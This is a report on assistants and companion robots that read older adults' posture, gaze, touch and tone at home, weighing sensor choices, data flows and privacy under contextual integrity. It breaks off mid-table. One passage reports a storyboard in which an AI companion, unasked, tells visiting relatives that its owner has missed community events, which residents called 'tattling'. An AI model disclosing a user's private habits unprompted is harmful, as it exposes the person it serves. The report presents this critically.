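# Assistants that read non-verbal cues in older adults' homes: choosing sensors and limiting the privacy costs

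## What non-verbal sensing is and what it records

Non-verbal sensing uses cameras, microphones, radar, pressure pads and similar sensors to detect what a person conveys without words, such as posture, gaze, facial expression, gesture, touch or tone of voice. Designers of AI assistants for older adults are interested in it because people constantly rely on these signals in conversation, while most voice assistants respond only to words. In this report, an assistant is an AI system that converses with or responds to a person at home. It may be built into a smart speaker, a smart display (a speaker with a screen and usually a camera), a companion robot or a robot pet.

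For *On Inclusion*, Cuadra, Baek and colleagues (2022) filmed an older visitor at a senior centre in a large US city asking an Amazon Echo Show 10, a smart display, for exercises for back pain. The display answered. The visitor then asked, "How about specifically for older adults?" The display did not respond, because the question did not begin with "Alexa", the wake word that activates it. At other moments, the same person leaned towards the display to speak to it. Anyone in the room could have understood that movement, but the Echo's software made no use of posture, even though the device had a camera.

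Amazon has since closed part of the gap. According to Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+*, people using the newest version of Alexa need not repeat the wake word for a follow-up question, and on some Echo Shows they can interrupt without it if they are in view of the camera and facing the screen. But Alexa+ works only in English so far, and seven of the 26 people Cuadra's team filmed spoke Spanish to the device. Amazon also acknowledges in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* that Alexa may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a follow-up request. This is a false activation, in which the assistant responds or records although the person did not address it.

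### Visual data, and two meanings of "haptic"

Unlike saying a wake word, most non-verbal cues are not deliberate. Cuadra and colleagues borrow the term "regulators" from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen for the small movements that people make without thinking and that keep a conversation going back and forth. A person who lives with a posture-reading assistant therefore gives it information without deciding to. To capture these movements, the sensor has to be running before they begin.

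Visual data are images or video and anything software computes from them, such as the outline of a body, the positions of its joints, or a label like "smiling". The definition includes computed data because a moving stick figure still shows how someone walks. It excludes radar and ultrasound because they produce no picture, but they can support some of the same conclusions. Kiplinger's *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*, from November 2026, gives the example of Vayyar Care, a small wall unit that detects falls without a camera by using radio waves to map a person's movement and posture, even in the dark.

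Product descriptions often confuse two meanings of "haptic". Haptic data are measurements of touch, pressure, force or vibration that a person's body produces, such as the load on a chair cushion or a stroke along a robot's back. A haptic device can also be one that produces sensations for a person to feel, such as a phone's buzz, and it need not measure anything about that person. The privacy questions concern the measurements, though one product can both measure and produce sensations.

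### Assistants on sale and on trial

The smart speaker is the simplest kind. Amazon's Echo Dot Max, from its 2025 range, has microphones and no camera, but it may sense more than sound. Amazon describes a common sensing system for the range that uses audio, ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar, an accelerometer (which registers motion) and Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI). CSI measures how a Wi-Fi signal changes as it crosses a room, and a moving body alters it. Amazon specifies that the Echo Show models use the camera but does not specify which models use the other sensors, so a buyer cannot tell from the announcement exactly what the Echo Dot Max senses.

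Smart displays add a camera, which has 13 megapixels on the 2025 Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11. Amazon's *About Camera Settings on Your Echo Show 8 (2025 release)* lists the features that depend on it. Household members can watch the room remotely through an app, and approved contacts can "drop in" by video without anyone answering. The display can also recognise enrolled faces, detect that somebody is near, and change its layout as a person approaches. To detect presence, it may also use ultrasound, sometimes combined with Wi-Fi signals.

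ElliQ is a swivelling tabletop companion robot for older adults. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, advertises that it responds to voice, gaze and touch, and has listed two cameras, four microphones and a temperature sensor in a specification that may describe an earlier model. According to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), the cameras and microphones monitor the surroundings to detect whether the user is nearby and to help decide whether ElliQ should start a conversation. This goes further than the Echo, which accepts a glance in place of a wake word, because ElliQ senses the person before they try to speak. ElliQ is also moving into publicly funded care, and Intuition Robotics (2026) announced in July that it had won reimbursement across Washington State.

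Robot pets depend more on touch. PARO, a robot seal that care homes use with people who have dementia, has sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and its own posture. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that a University of New Hampshire laboratory asked small groups of older adults in memory care units what kind of robot they would like as a home companion, and many preferred something like a pet.

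The laboratory itself is testing a wheeled robot called Stretch 4, which rolls out of the hallway to prompt a man with dementia to exercise, eat and drink. He and his wife are both 59, younger than most of the people such robots are meant for. A robot that comes to find someone takes its sensors into rooms where the household might never have put a camera.

### From sensor to storage

A signal passes through several stages between a person's body and a stored record, and a maker's privacy assurance often covers only one of them. An example is the earlier case of a person leaning towards the screen, this time in a kitchen with a current Echo Show.

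The sensor, a camera or an ultrasound emitter, yields raw data in the form of video frames or returning echoes. Software on the display turns these into derived data, such as a distance or the label "facing the screen". It then uses the derived data to make an inference about who the person is or what she wants. This is the fragile step, because a camera can observe leaning but not a wish to talk. Cuadra and colleagues, working from video they could replay, found that laughter and raised eyebrows accompanied both good and bad exchanges. The system then responds by changing the layout, opening the microphone or sending an alert to a relative's phone. A copy of the data can remain from any stage, although diagrams of such systems usually show storage last.

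A device can keep the original data after deriving new data from it. When someone enrols in face recognition on an Echo Show, the display converts images of their face into vectors (strings of numbers), with one vector for each angle. According to Amazon Science, it also keeps the images so that a later version of the software can revise the vectors without the person having to enrol again, and both the images and the vectors stay on the device.

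An Amazon Echo listens for its wake word on the device and, when it detects a match, streams a recording to Amazon's servers. The servers check for the wake word again and end the stream if they do not find it, so some sound leaves the home even when they catch a false activation. Amazon transcribes each request and has people review what it calls an extremely small sample of interactions. It may also share the text of a request, but not the recording, with outside developers whose services the person uses.

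Images can stay in the home when the task is simple. Amazon's *What Is Adaptive Content?* promises that images used to adjust the display's layout to the viewer's distance are processed on the device and never sent to the cloud. This on-device processing analyzes data in the home without sending the raw data to a company's servers. Amazon makes the same promise for hand gestures, as does Google for gestures on its Nest devices.

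Such promises don't cover what the device infers from the images. When an Echo Show detects an enrolled face, Alexa "may send a signal to the cloud" to fetch that person's reminders, so the fact that she is there can leave the home even though the picture doesn't. Contacts who have permission to drop in can also see whether someone has recently been near the display, which Alexa infers from requests and motion sensors. Live video leaves the home too if the household uses remote viewing or a contact drops in, although the display blurs the first moments of a drop-in.

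ElliQ is designed to send data farther from the user's home. Under its policy, Intuition Robotics may collect the contents of a user's interactions, including video and audio, and it stores personal information in other companies' cloud storage. It keeps that information for at least six years after the person stops using the robot, unless they withdraw consent. These are all makers' accounts of their own systems, and past storage incidents, which a later section covers, are a reason to check whether the makers keep their commitments.

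### Where usability and privacy pull apart

In the position paper *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (May 2025), Larubbio, Grba and Freed write that older adults want technologies to take non-verbal cues into account, but that doing so "may require processing and storing data from visual or haptic sensors". More natural conversation therefore appears to need more data about the person, so usability and privacy can conflict.

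The first half of that argument has less support than it seems to. Larubbio and colleagues cite two studies as evidence of the wish. One is about older adults communicating with other people in virtual reality, and the other is the senior-centre study by Cuadra and colleagues, who watched people use a smart display. The researchers proposed that an assistant should respond to a lean based on their own interpretation of the video. People clearly struggled to get the device to respond, but that is not evidence that they would want a camera at home to solve the problem.

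The "may" in the second half is important because the conflict is a matter of degree. It depends on the cue, the sensor and the stage at which the system stops keeping data. Tone of voice is a non-verbal cue, and the microphone already captures it. A display can process a person's lean without storing any data. Some failures can be addressed without sensing. Cuadra and colleagues also suggest a button, possibly a wearable one, or a telephone handset that wakes the assistant when the person picks it up.

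On-device processing does not remove the privacy cost. Cuadra and colleagues warn that a speaker whose camera can always observe the room may make surveillance by the company or remote family members seem normal, even if no image leaves the device. Protecting privacy can also require more sensing. Larubbio and colleagues describe a co-design study in which older adults wanted control over whether an assistant mentions sensitive matters when someone they do not trust is nearby. To decide this automatically, the assistant would have to detect who else is in the room. That person is a bystander, someone the system senses who is not its intended user.

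### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, developed in the 2000s, holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. If privacy required secrecy instead, every one of these systems would violate it, but so would a conversation with a neighbour, who also sees the person lean and smile. In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow is described by five things: the person the information is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves. Changing any one of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

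Here is the lean in the kitchen as one flow, beside a second flow that can start from the same moment.

| Parameter | The display reads the lean | A daughter checks from her phone |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The older woman in the kitchen | The same woman |
| Sender | The woman herself, by leaning | The display, through the company's servers |
| Recipient | Software on the display | Her daughter |
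| Type of information | Posture and direction of gaze | Whether someone has been near the display |
| Conditions of the flow | Used to answer this question; images stay on the device | Permission granted once, in the app's settings |

The second flow carries far less detail than the first but may well be more troubling. A daughter who telephones every morning also learns that her mother is up, but her mother chooses to answer. The indicator gives the daughter this information without any action by her mother, who may have forgotten that it exists. Whether this breaks a norm depends on the family and on the mother's health. Larubbio and colleagues cite a study in which older adults looked at storyboards of an assistant sharing information with carers. The participants wanted the assistant to preserve their agency for as long as possible and to share more if their health declined. The condition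 for sharing would then change over time, even if the subject, the recipient and the type of information stayed the same.

In Nissenbaum's theory, breaking a norm counts against a new flow of information, but the flow can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A fall alert to a neighbour might meet this condition even though no earlier custom covers it.

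The harder problem for home assistants is deciding which setting applies. A kitchen is a family setting, but a robot there may ask about sleep and medication as a clinician would, and the company behind it is a consumer business. For example, Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, has advertised itself as fully compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In its 2025 policy, the company says HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ because it is a companion service, but undertakes to follow the law's rules as far as it reasonably can. Someone who tells the robot how she slept may think of it as talking to a nurse, but under the same policy the company may use her personal information to send her promotional messages.

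## Deciding which cues the assistant should read

If an assistant never reads a cue, nobody has to decide where data about it may go. The choice of cues therefore comes before the choice of sensor, and it makes sense to start with what goes wrong when an assistant responds only to words. The most detailed record of these failures is the senior-centre study by Cuadra and colleagues, in which the visitor asked about back pain. The study is small and Amazon has changed the Echo's software since, but the researchers replayed film of each exchange. Most earlier work on older adults and voice assistants relied on interviews, product reviews or usage logs, which omit requests that never woke the device.

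### How the exchanges failed

The team set up booths beside the food pantry queues at two senior centres. Participants faced an Echo Show 10 on a table, and a camera behind the device filmed them. Twenty-six people took part, 20 of them women. Their average age was 73, and 19 had never used a voice assistant. The researchers told the newcomers to say "Alexa" and then a command, pointed out signs with sample requests, and otherwise let people talk to the device as they liked. One researcher stayed nearby and helped when somebody got stuck.

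The researchers then cut the film into 221 segments, lasting just under 57 minutes in all. Each began when a person addressed Alexa and ended when they addressed it again or something interrupted them. Sixty-eight segments succeeded (31%), 92 failed (42%) and 61 were ambiguous (28%), for instance because a person had said "thank you" and it was unclear whether Alexa should have replied. One long session supplied 44 of the segments and about a third of the footage, so the totals depend heavily on how that session went.

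In 70% of the 92 failures (about 64, or 29% of all 221 segments), the person had mispronounced the wake word or left it out. Some people said "Alexia" or "Alessa". Thirteen of the 26 people omitted the word at least once when starting an exchange, and seven put it at the end of a request, where a speaker might well put a person's name.

People also could not tell when the device was listening. The Echo shows this with a blue line whose light and colour change, but many participants never noticed it. One man told the display about his mask, his retirement and his vitamins, and wished it a great day, all while it was not listening.

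Other exchanges broke down after the device woke. One woman asking for the weather in Paris took a deep breath before naming the city, and Alexa interrupted with the local forecast. Another politely gave her name before asking about the temperature, and Alexa cut her off and began a routine for learning her voice. Three participants completed that routine without understanding its purpose. At the end, Alexa suggested a sentence that other people could use to enrol, and all three repeated it back to the device.

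A person on the telephone could have handled nearly all of this without seeing anyone. They would not have needed to hear their name first, and they would have waited for the woman to finish her breath. Cuadra and colleagues point out that Alexa could have answered the retired man if it had seen him looking at it and talking, but this does not show that it needed to see him. Answering him would also have meant processing everything he said about his health, which he may or may not have expected.

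Younger adults have these difficulties too. The researchers note that an earlier analysis of usage logs from people aged 18 to 64 also found many failed requests, and many in which the person said only the wake word.

### Cues the researchers could read

To find out which movements were informative, the researchers noted every visible change in gaze, posture and facial expression, and judged whether it went with a good or a bad exchange. Leaning forward was the most useful cue. They counted 77 instances from 17 people, who looked at the display as they leaned. Thirteen people leaned in when starting a request, and twelve did so to repair a failed exchange, usually because Alexa had not responded. People tended to move back once they had an answer, and then leaned in again for the next question.

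Nodding was consistently a sign that something had gone well. One participant asked Alexa about the weather and nodded with raised eyebrows four seconds after it finished answering. The researchers suggest that an assistant could take a small nod to mean that an exchange had succeeded, so that it doesn't apologise for or try to correct an answer that was fine.

Laughter was much harder to interpret. One woman mistook the suggestions on the screen for instructions and laughed while she was stuck asking the same question over and over. Another laughed when Alexa finally responded after several failed attempts. The researchers interpreted the first laugh as frustration and the second as relief, but they could do this only because they knew what had come before. Raised eyebrows were also ambiguous, since they accompanied the nod in the weather exchange but also appeared when a woman was growing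 tired of Alexa's requests to repeat phrases.

| Cue | People who showed it at least once (of 26) | What it accompanied |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning forward | 17 | Starting a request, trying again, or listening |
| Looking to other people for input | 15 | Uncertainty about what to do |
| Laughing | 10 | Frustration or relief |
| Raising the eyebrows | 9 | Good and bad exchanges |
| Waving the hands | 9 | Good and bad exchanges |
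| Looking away | 8 | Good and bad exchanges |
| Nodding | 8 | An exchange that had gone well |
| Furrowing the eyebrows | 7 | Good and bad exchanges |

Cuadra and colleagues propose that leaning in while looking at the device could replace the wake word, but their own counts suggest some problems with this. Nine of the 26 people never leaned. Seven leaned in while Alexa was speaking, possibly to hear it better, and an assistant that treated every lean as a new request might have stopped talking. Many of the leans came after Alexa had failed to respond, so people might lean less often towards a device that responded reliably.

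Calling the cue reliable raises a larger problem. "Reliable" here means that researchers who could replay the film found the cue consistent and settled any disagreements by discussion. They did not report how often they had agreed before discussing it. Everyone they filmed had also come to the booth to talk to the display, so a lean towards it was nearly always related to the conversation. In a kitchen, people lean towards the counter to reach the kettle or read a label. The researchers did not film anyone doing that, so their results cannot show how many false activations a lean-activated assistant would produce in a day.

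The second most common cue in the table, turning to somebody else for help, is also less useful at home. Fifteen people did this, and it is a good sign that a person is stuck. But a person who lives alone has nobody to turn to and may stop what they are doing instead.

Software would also have to work from worse pictures than the researchers had. In a humanoid robot experiment described in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), for example, poor lighting, distance and the participants' downward gaze made the automatic readings of facial emotion so unreliable that the team discarded them all.

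### Tone of voice, and a problem with the evidence

Cuadra and colleagues examined whether tone of voice, which needs no extra sensor, affected the outcome. They excluded every segment in which the person got the wake word wrong. Of the 88 segments left, 48 succeeded. They then compared the tones they had heard.

All three segments in an upset tone succeeded, as did 71% of the eight in an exaggerated tone. The success rate was 59% for the 11 friendly segments, 53% for the 42 neutral ones, 26% for the ten excited ones and 22% for the eight nervous ones. The researchers adjusted the percentages for group size, so they don't convert into whole numbers of segments. They called Alexa's friendly voice deceptive because the device had more trouble with people who spoke to it in a friendly way than with people who sounded angry.

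This observation rests on three angry segments, and the researchers partly prompted the anger. When Alexa repeatedly failed to respond, they encouraged people to speak louder. If that did not work, they suggested that people imagine they were upset with it. So an upset voice was probably also louder, and the device may have been responding to the volume. One Spanish-speaking woman answered the suggestion with "yo no hablo tan duro". The researchers translate this as "I don't speak so strongly", but in several Latin American countries "hablar duro" means to speak loudly. She stopped after four failed attempts and never woke the device.

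If volume was the cause, the remedy is a microphone that picks up quiet speech. Software that labels a voice as nervous or upset would not help her, and it would record her apparent state of mind, which is not needed to tell her the weather.

### Do older adults want assistants to read them?

Larubbio and colleagues cite two studies for this wish. The virtual-reality study comes closer to a request than the senior-centre study, but the request was not about assistants. *Interrogating social virtual reality as a communication medium for older adults* (Baker, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes three workshops with 25 people aged 70 to 81. The participants wore headsets and talked in groups of four on a virtual island, where each appeared as an avatar (an animated figure that copied their movements).

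In *The Technology Explorers*, a book chapter about the same project, Baker, Waycott and colleagues report that participants wanted, above all, for the avatars' faces to show emotion. Without it, they compared their avatars to zombies, dolls and marionettes. Violet (a pseudonym) asked for a more smiley face because "if you are interacting with someone, you want to be smiling". Participants also wanted accurate body tracking. The cameras sometimes misjudged a movement and made an avatar's hands jitter, which one man likened to Parkinson's disease.

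Violet wanted the other people in the conversation to see her smile, and wasn't asking for a machine to infer her feelings from it. In terms of contextual integrity, the type of information is the same but the recipient is different. A later study by Broll and Döring (2026) also looked at non-verbal communication between people. In it, 16 older adults in Germany used wearable augmented reality, which adds virtual images to the real surroundings, to talk to a realistic avatar of a person who was elsewhere.

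A follow-up to the Australian workshops contains the best argument for automatic reading, and also a good argument against it. *Avatar-Mediated Communication in Social VR* (Baker, Waycott and colleagues, 2021) reports on a five-month trial with 16 people from the same project. This time participants could change their avatar's expression by pushing a joystick in one of four directions. Some managed it, but most found it unnatural to do while talking, and several made their avatars look sad or angry when they meant to smile. The researchers concluded from these older people's experience with manual control that the system should ideally show emotions automatically.

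Other findings from the same trial weaken the case for reading users' faces. The avatars' lips moved in time with the user's voice and their eye movements were simulated, so neither feature needed a camera trained on the user's face. With minor exceptions, participants found both effective. One participant, Yulia, who had talked in the sessions about losing her sister in a bombed building during the Second World War, preferred to have her expression hidden. She said personal questions were easier to answer through an avatar because "I can keep my feelings hidden from you". Holly, a shy participant, said she talked more freely in the sessions than she would have around a real table. Baker and colleagues call for research into whether and when older people want to share or hide their emotions, which a designer of a face-reading assistant would also need to know.

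More direct evidence comes from studies that asked older adults what they want from an assistant. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found that people wanted one assistant that had several functions, conversed in natural language, could be personalised and gave them full control. Acceptance was generally low, for reasons that included doubts about the benefits and concerns about independence and privacy. Most of the studies took place in richer countries, and their participants were disproportionately women and highly educated, so the people at the food pantries may have had other priorities.

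Older adults who want natural conversation do not necessarily want an assistant that reads body language. Summarising earlier research, *Beyond Functionality* (Hu, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reports that older adults want a genuine two-way conversation and may lose interest if an assistant seems too robotic. It does not treat this as a demand for more advanced or autonomous AI. The qualities it discusses are mostly things the assistant produces, such as the pace of its speech, its politeness and its personality, and an assistant can speak slowly and warmly without observing the listener. In the paper's own co-design sessions, 20 older adults likewise described the character they would like an assistant to have.

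Human-likeness can also put people off. Larubbio and colleagues cite a study in which older adults found a human-like conversational style inauthentic and uncanny in some settings, including mental health. They also summarise *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company* (2021), in which Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues interviewed participants about three kinds of robot companion: a voice companion, a toy-like vehicle and a robotic dog. Participants sometimes found the toy-like designs infantilising. They generally praised the dog for the empathy and control it offered, although preferences varied with personality. Perhaps its empathy did not seem false partly because a dog does not pretend to understand a conversation. The section on touch covers what people want a robot pet to do when they touch it.

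An assistant may lose its appeal if it reads people too closely. Cuadra, Bethune and colleagues, in *Designing Voice-First Ambient Interfaces to Support Aging in Place* (2023), followed five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone with an Echo Show for about two months. One of them, who sometimes felt judged by other people, valued Alexa as a companion that did not judge her. She might feel differently about a display that monitored her face for signs of disapproval or distress, though the researchers did not ask about one.

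*Not in the Café* reports on focus groups that LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held in February and March 2025 with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. The prototypes they demonstrated worked by voice alone, but the residents' complaints about existing assistants are also relevant to a device that reads gestures or emotions. One resident said her household had been thinking of buying a device like Alexa until their daughter's "started interjecting in conversations when we weren't talking to it". Similar false activations had led many others to think such devices were always listening. An assistant that also activated by mistake when somebody leaned would give them more reason to think so.

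The residents also objected to a storyboard in which an AI companion remarked, in front of visiting relatives, that its owner had not been to a community event for over a week. One resident called it "tattling". Nobody had asked the companion to speak. Any assistant that acts on what it detects without waiting for a request carries this risk, because the person can't prevent a disclosure by not asking for it.

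The claim that older adults want assistants to take account of non-verbal cues therefore goes beyond this evidence. People want to talk normally, be understood, and stay in charge of the exchange. An assistant that reads their posture might help with the first two but leave them less in charge. A later section considers whether they would accept a camera for this purpose.

A designer who wants to know what a group thinks should probably let them try something first. The Australian participants first suggested that virtual reality would be good for other older people, such as those in residential care. They started to say what they themselves wanted only after using it.

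### Would a button do?

A sensor that detects leaning would mainly serve to wake the assistant when the person has not said the wake word properly. The button or handset that Cuadra and colleagues suggest would address the same failures. The researchers did not build or test either, so the benefit has to be estimated.

Of the 88 segments in which people got the wake word right, 48 (55%) succeeded. If a button had prevented the 64 or so wake-word failures and those segments had then succeeded at the same rate, about 35 more would have succeeded, raising the overall success rate from 31% to roughly 47%. A perfect lean detector could do no better on the same failures, and it would not help people who never leaned. The estimate for the button is also generous, because it assumes that people always remember to press it.

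The same comparison is possible for the other failures. The researchers suggested the button, the handset, the clearer screen signals and the longer listening time below. The remaining changes are possibilities inferred from the failures.

| Failure | Change that needs no new sensing of the person | Who it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| The person omits or mispronounces the wake word, or says it last | A button or a handset | Someone with full hands, or who forgets the button |
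| The person talks while the device is not listening | A screen that goes dark, or an on-screen figure that looks away | Someone with poor eyesight |
| Alexa interrupts during a pause | A longer listening time, or a handset that keeps the person's turn open | Someone who wants quick answers |
| A polite introduction starts voice training | A plain question about whether to start it | Someone who agrees to whatever the device proposes |
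| The device misses a soft voice | A microphone close to the mouth, as in a handset | Someone who cannot hold a handset |
| The answer is wrong and the person gives up | A spoken "Was that what you wanted?" | Someone too discouraged to reply |

The handset appears three times because it brings the microphone close to the mouth, and because lifting and replacing it show when the conversation begins and ends. Most people in their seventies have also used one all their lives. But if somebody leaves it off the hook, the microphone stays open until the software closes it. A wearable button avoids that problem and can be pressed from another room, but only if the person is wearing it.

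A clearer listening signal would have helped the man who talked about his retirement, but it is hard to find one that people notice. In *What Does a Meow Mean?*, Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026) tested signals for a robot cat designed for older adults who live alone. They revised the signals in response to a focus group, then ran a large online experiment in which people over 65 tried to work out what the robot was communicating from cat sounds and icons on a small display. Participants did well with both, but their accuracy often fell without the icons and sometimes improved without the sounds. The sounds helped mainly with strong sentiments, for example when the robot purred in response to petting.

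For an assistant, this favours a picture or a word on the screen over a chime. However, people in an online experiment are already looking at the signals, unlike a person at a stove with her back to the display. The blue line failed even with people sitting or standing right in front of it.

A screen that goes dark whenever the device stops listening would be hard to miss, but it would remove the suggested requests that many participants relied on. Cuadra and colleagues also suggest that a display with a moving screen, like the Echo Show 10, could turn away when it is not listening. They cite Tama, an experimental speaker that detects a person's gaze and turns its head to meet it. A screen that only turns away at the end of an exchange would not need Tama's gaze sensor.

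It would also help if the assistant were consistent about when it needs the wake word. The Echo in the study accepted answers without it during a trivia game, then required it again afterwards. Amazon has since added a follow-up feature that would probably have let the visitor ask her second question about back pain, but it also gives people another exception to remember. Larubbio and colleagues cite research in which older adults preferred to learn without making errors, but had to start again after a failed request with no explanation of what had gone wrong. Some tried to avoid mistakes, which made it harder for them to learn the system. Even a simple message such as "I wasn't listening. Press the button and ask again" would require the device to detect that somebody had spoken to it, so it is better to show beforehand whether it is listening.

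These simpler designs won't be enough for some people. Cuadra and colleagues cite a study by Masina and colleagues in which people with motor, linguistic and cognitive impairments could use a voice assistant effectively if they could repeat full sentences and scored above 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking. Someone below that score may forget a button as easily as a wake word, and someone with severe arthritis or weakness after a stroke may be unable to press one. A system that responds to a deliberate gesture or a look could help these people where the simpler designs can't. A designer would have to test the cue with them, though, because they were not the people at the booths, and a lean means little if the person cannot sit upright.

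People in the virtual-reality trial could not operate a joystick while thinking about what to say. A control that they had to hold down or adjust throughout a conversation might fail in the same way. A wake button is easier to use because they press it only once, before they start speaking.

The practical course is to try the simplest of these changes in the person's home for a few weeks and ask her, or somebody who lives with her, to write down failed attempts, since the device's log will miss many of them. If most of the remaining failures come from a quiet voice, she needs a better microphone, but if they come from a hand that can no longer press a button, a sensor is worth considering, and the designer knows the one movement it has to recognise.

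## Choosing a sensor for posture, gaze and facial expression

A sensor has to record more to detect a smaller cue. Leaning forward moves the whole upper body, which radar can detect without a camera. A glance moves the eyes by only a few millimetres, so detecting it takes a camera with a clear view of the face, and that camera also records any visitors or pill packets in view. Designers should therefore decide which movement they need to detect, then look for the crudest sensor that can detect it.

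The sensor also has to work in a real home. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots and ambient sensors, which are fixed in a room or in furniture, and calls both kinds of home "extreme" environments. Furniture gets moved, the light changes through the day, and walking frames block the view. In a private home, there is usually nobody there to fix the system when it fails.

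### What each sensor can capture

| Sensor | How it works | Cues it can capture | Cues it misses | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Records visible light as pictures | Posture, gesture, head direction; gaze and expression if the face is close and well lit | Most cues in the dark or behind furniture | Faces, clothes, visitors, papers, medicines, the state of the room |
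| Depth camera | Measures the distance to each point in view, usually with infrared light that it emits | Posture, leaning, gesture, some head direction | Fine gaze and most expressions; sunlight and shiny surfaces interfere | Body shape, way of walking, layout of the room |
| Thermal camera | Records the heat that bodies give off | Presence, outline, large gestures | Gaze and most expressions | Way of walking, number of people present, even in the dark |
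| Millimetre-wave radar | Sends out short radio waves and analyses the echoes | Sitting down, standing up, lying down, moving closer | Gaze, expression, small hand movements, a person who keeps still | Build, way of moving, daily routine, sometimes breathing |
| Wi-Fi sensing | Measures how a body alters signals between Wi-Fi devices | Presence and large movements | Gaze, expression, most gestures | Identity, number of people, sometimes breathing |

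Product descriptions often use "thermal" loosely, lumping together two infrared bands that *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026) separates in its comparison of eight kinds of sensor. Long-wave infrared cameras record body heat, while near-infrared cameras, common in night vision, record reflected light. The researchers made their near-infrared cameras by changing the filters in ordinary webcams. A family told that a "thermal" camera cannot show faces should ask which kind it is.

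Radar measures distance much better than direction. *Beyond Gait* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a radar unit that sends out waves of steadily rising frequency. Software works out a person's distance from the difference between the outgoing wave and its echo, their speed from changes between successive echoes, and their direction from differences between the antennas. The unit could separate points 8.4 cm apart in distance, but only about 29 degrees apart in direction, or about a metre at a range of two metres. So it should be able to detect someone leaning towards it, but not which way they are pointing.

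The radar team's software was 95.7% accurate at recognising whether people outside its training data were upright, sitting, lying down or changing between these positions. These people were 11 volunteers following a script in a conference room, and the team did not test leaning. To filter out furniture, the software deletes echoes from anything stationary, so it also loses people once they stop moving.

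Wi-Fi did much worse than cameras in the one like-for-like test of activity recognition. In *MultiGait*, software had to distinguish four kinds of walking (normal, fast, with a backpack and with a bottle crate) in people it had not been trained on. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The colour, depth and infrared cameras scored 89% to 98%, depending on the camera and its position, while radar scored 31% to 65% and Wi-Fi 34% to 46%. *MultiGait* reused software built for identifying people, so specialised software would probably do better, but an assistant would have to detect much smaller changes than carrying a crate, such as leaning towards a screen.

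### From video to "leaning towards me"

Take a colour camera on a smart display, and a woman sitting at the kitchen table. A typical system goes through five steps.

1. A detector finds each person in the frame and draws a box around them. A tracker matches the boxes from frame to frame, so that the software does not confuse the woman with a visitor who walks past.
2. A pose estimator locates the joints inside the box, such as the shoulders, elbows and hips, and attaches a confidence score to each. Early versions gave flat positions in the picture, but newer ones can estimate three dimensions from a single colour camera.
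3. The software calculates the lean, for example by comparing the line from hips to shoulders with the vertical, or by checking whether the shoulders have come closer than the hips.
4. It estimates where she is looking. The positions of her eyes, nose and mouth give the direction of her head, and a close-up of the eyes can refine the estimate.
5. It combines the lean and the gaze into one score. If the score stays above a set threshold for long enough, the assistant wakes.

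The third step is hard because when somebody leans towards an ordinary camera, their joints barely move across the picture. If the woman is 1.5 metres away and comes 20 cm closer, her shoulders look about 15% wider, but their apparent width also changes when she turns. A depth camera measures the 20 cm directly. The table may hide her hips from either camera, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list furniture, mobility aids and a limited range of motion among the unsolved problems of pose estimation in aged care. A person with a curved spine may lean forward all day, so the software would need to look for a change from their usual posture rather than for a fixed angle.

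A small error in estimating gaze direction matters more as distance increases. At two metres, an error of five degrees shifts the point the person seems to be looking at by 17 cm, which could be the distance between the display and the kettle next to it. Head direction is coarser, but the software can estimate it from a less detailed picture, and it may be enough for waking a device.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a system in a cluttered room use cautious thresholds and wait for about one second of stable pose before accepting a gesture. The delay would stop the system from mistaking many reaches past the display for gestures, but it could also exclude people with a tremor who cannot hold a position that long. Requiring a stable pose suits cameras better than radar, since radar software that deletes stationary echoes may lose a person who is holding still.

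Gesture recognition has been highly accurate in recent laboratory tests. DiG-Net, a 2025 system cited in the review, recognised gestures at long range with 97.3% accuracy. But according to the review, models trained in laboratories often fail in real homes, and they perform poorly on atypical gestures and on speech patterns common in older adults.

### Models that take the video directly

A vision-language model takes pictures or video and a question in ordinary language, and answers in text. Instead of building the five steps, a designer could give the model a few seconds of video and ask, "Is this woman trying to get the display's attention?"

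The main advantage of giving a model the whole picture is context. The model can use the kettle, the cup in the woman's hand and the friend she is talking to. A set of joint positions leaves out the kettle, so it looks much the same whether she is leaning towards the kettle or the display. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues credit models that use the whole picture with a similar advance in recognising emotion, where older systems relied on the face alone.

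The same feature makes vision-language models worse for privacy. In the five-step version, the device can delete the picture once it has the joints and the head direction, but a vision-language model needs the picture itself. If the model is too large to run on the display, the video has to leave the home. The system's purpose is also easier to change. A detector built to recognize leaning can do only that, whereas the company could later use a vision-language model to check whether the woman looks unwell or who is visiting her, without changing the hardware.

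A model that answers "yes" or "no" may also lack a threshold setting that trades missed requests against false activations, so the designer has to find the balance by rewording the question and counting the errors. One compromise is to keep the first two steps and replace only the interpretation. GestLLM, another 2025 system in the review, extracts landmarks from the image with a conventional program and passes them to a language model, which can interpret gestures it was not specifically trained on. The language model doesn't receive the image, but it also gets no information about nearby objects, such as the kettle.

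### How often would a lean wake the assistant by mistake?

Most leans in a kitchen have nothing to do with the assistant, and this matters more than the detector's accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose a woman leans near the display 200 times a day and means 10 of those leans for the assistant. If the detector picks up 95% of the intended leans and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, half of the leans it accepts will not be meant for the assistant.

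| | Meant for the display | Not meant for it | All leans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant wakes | 9.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
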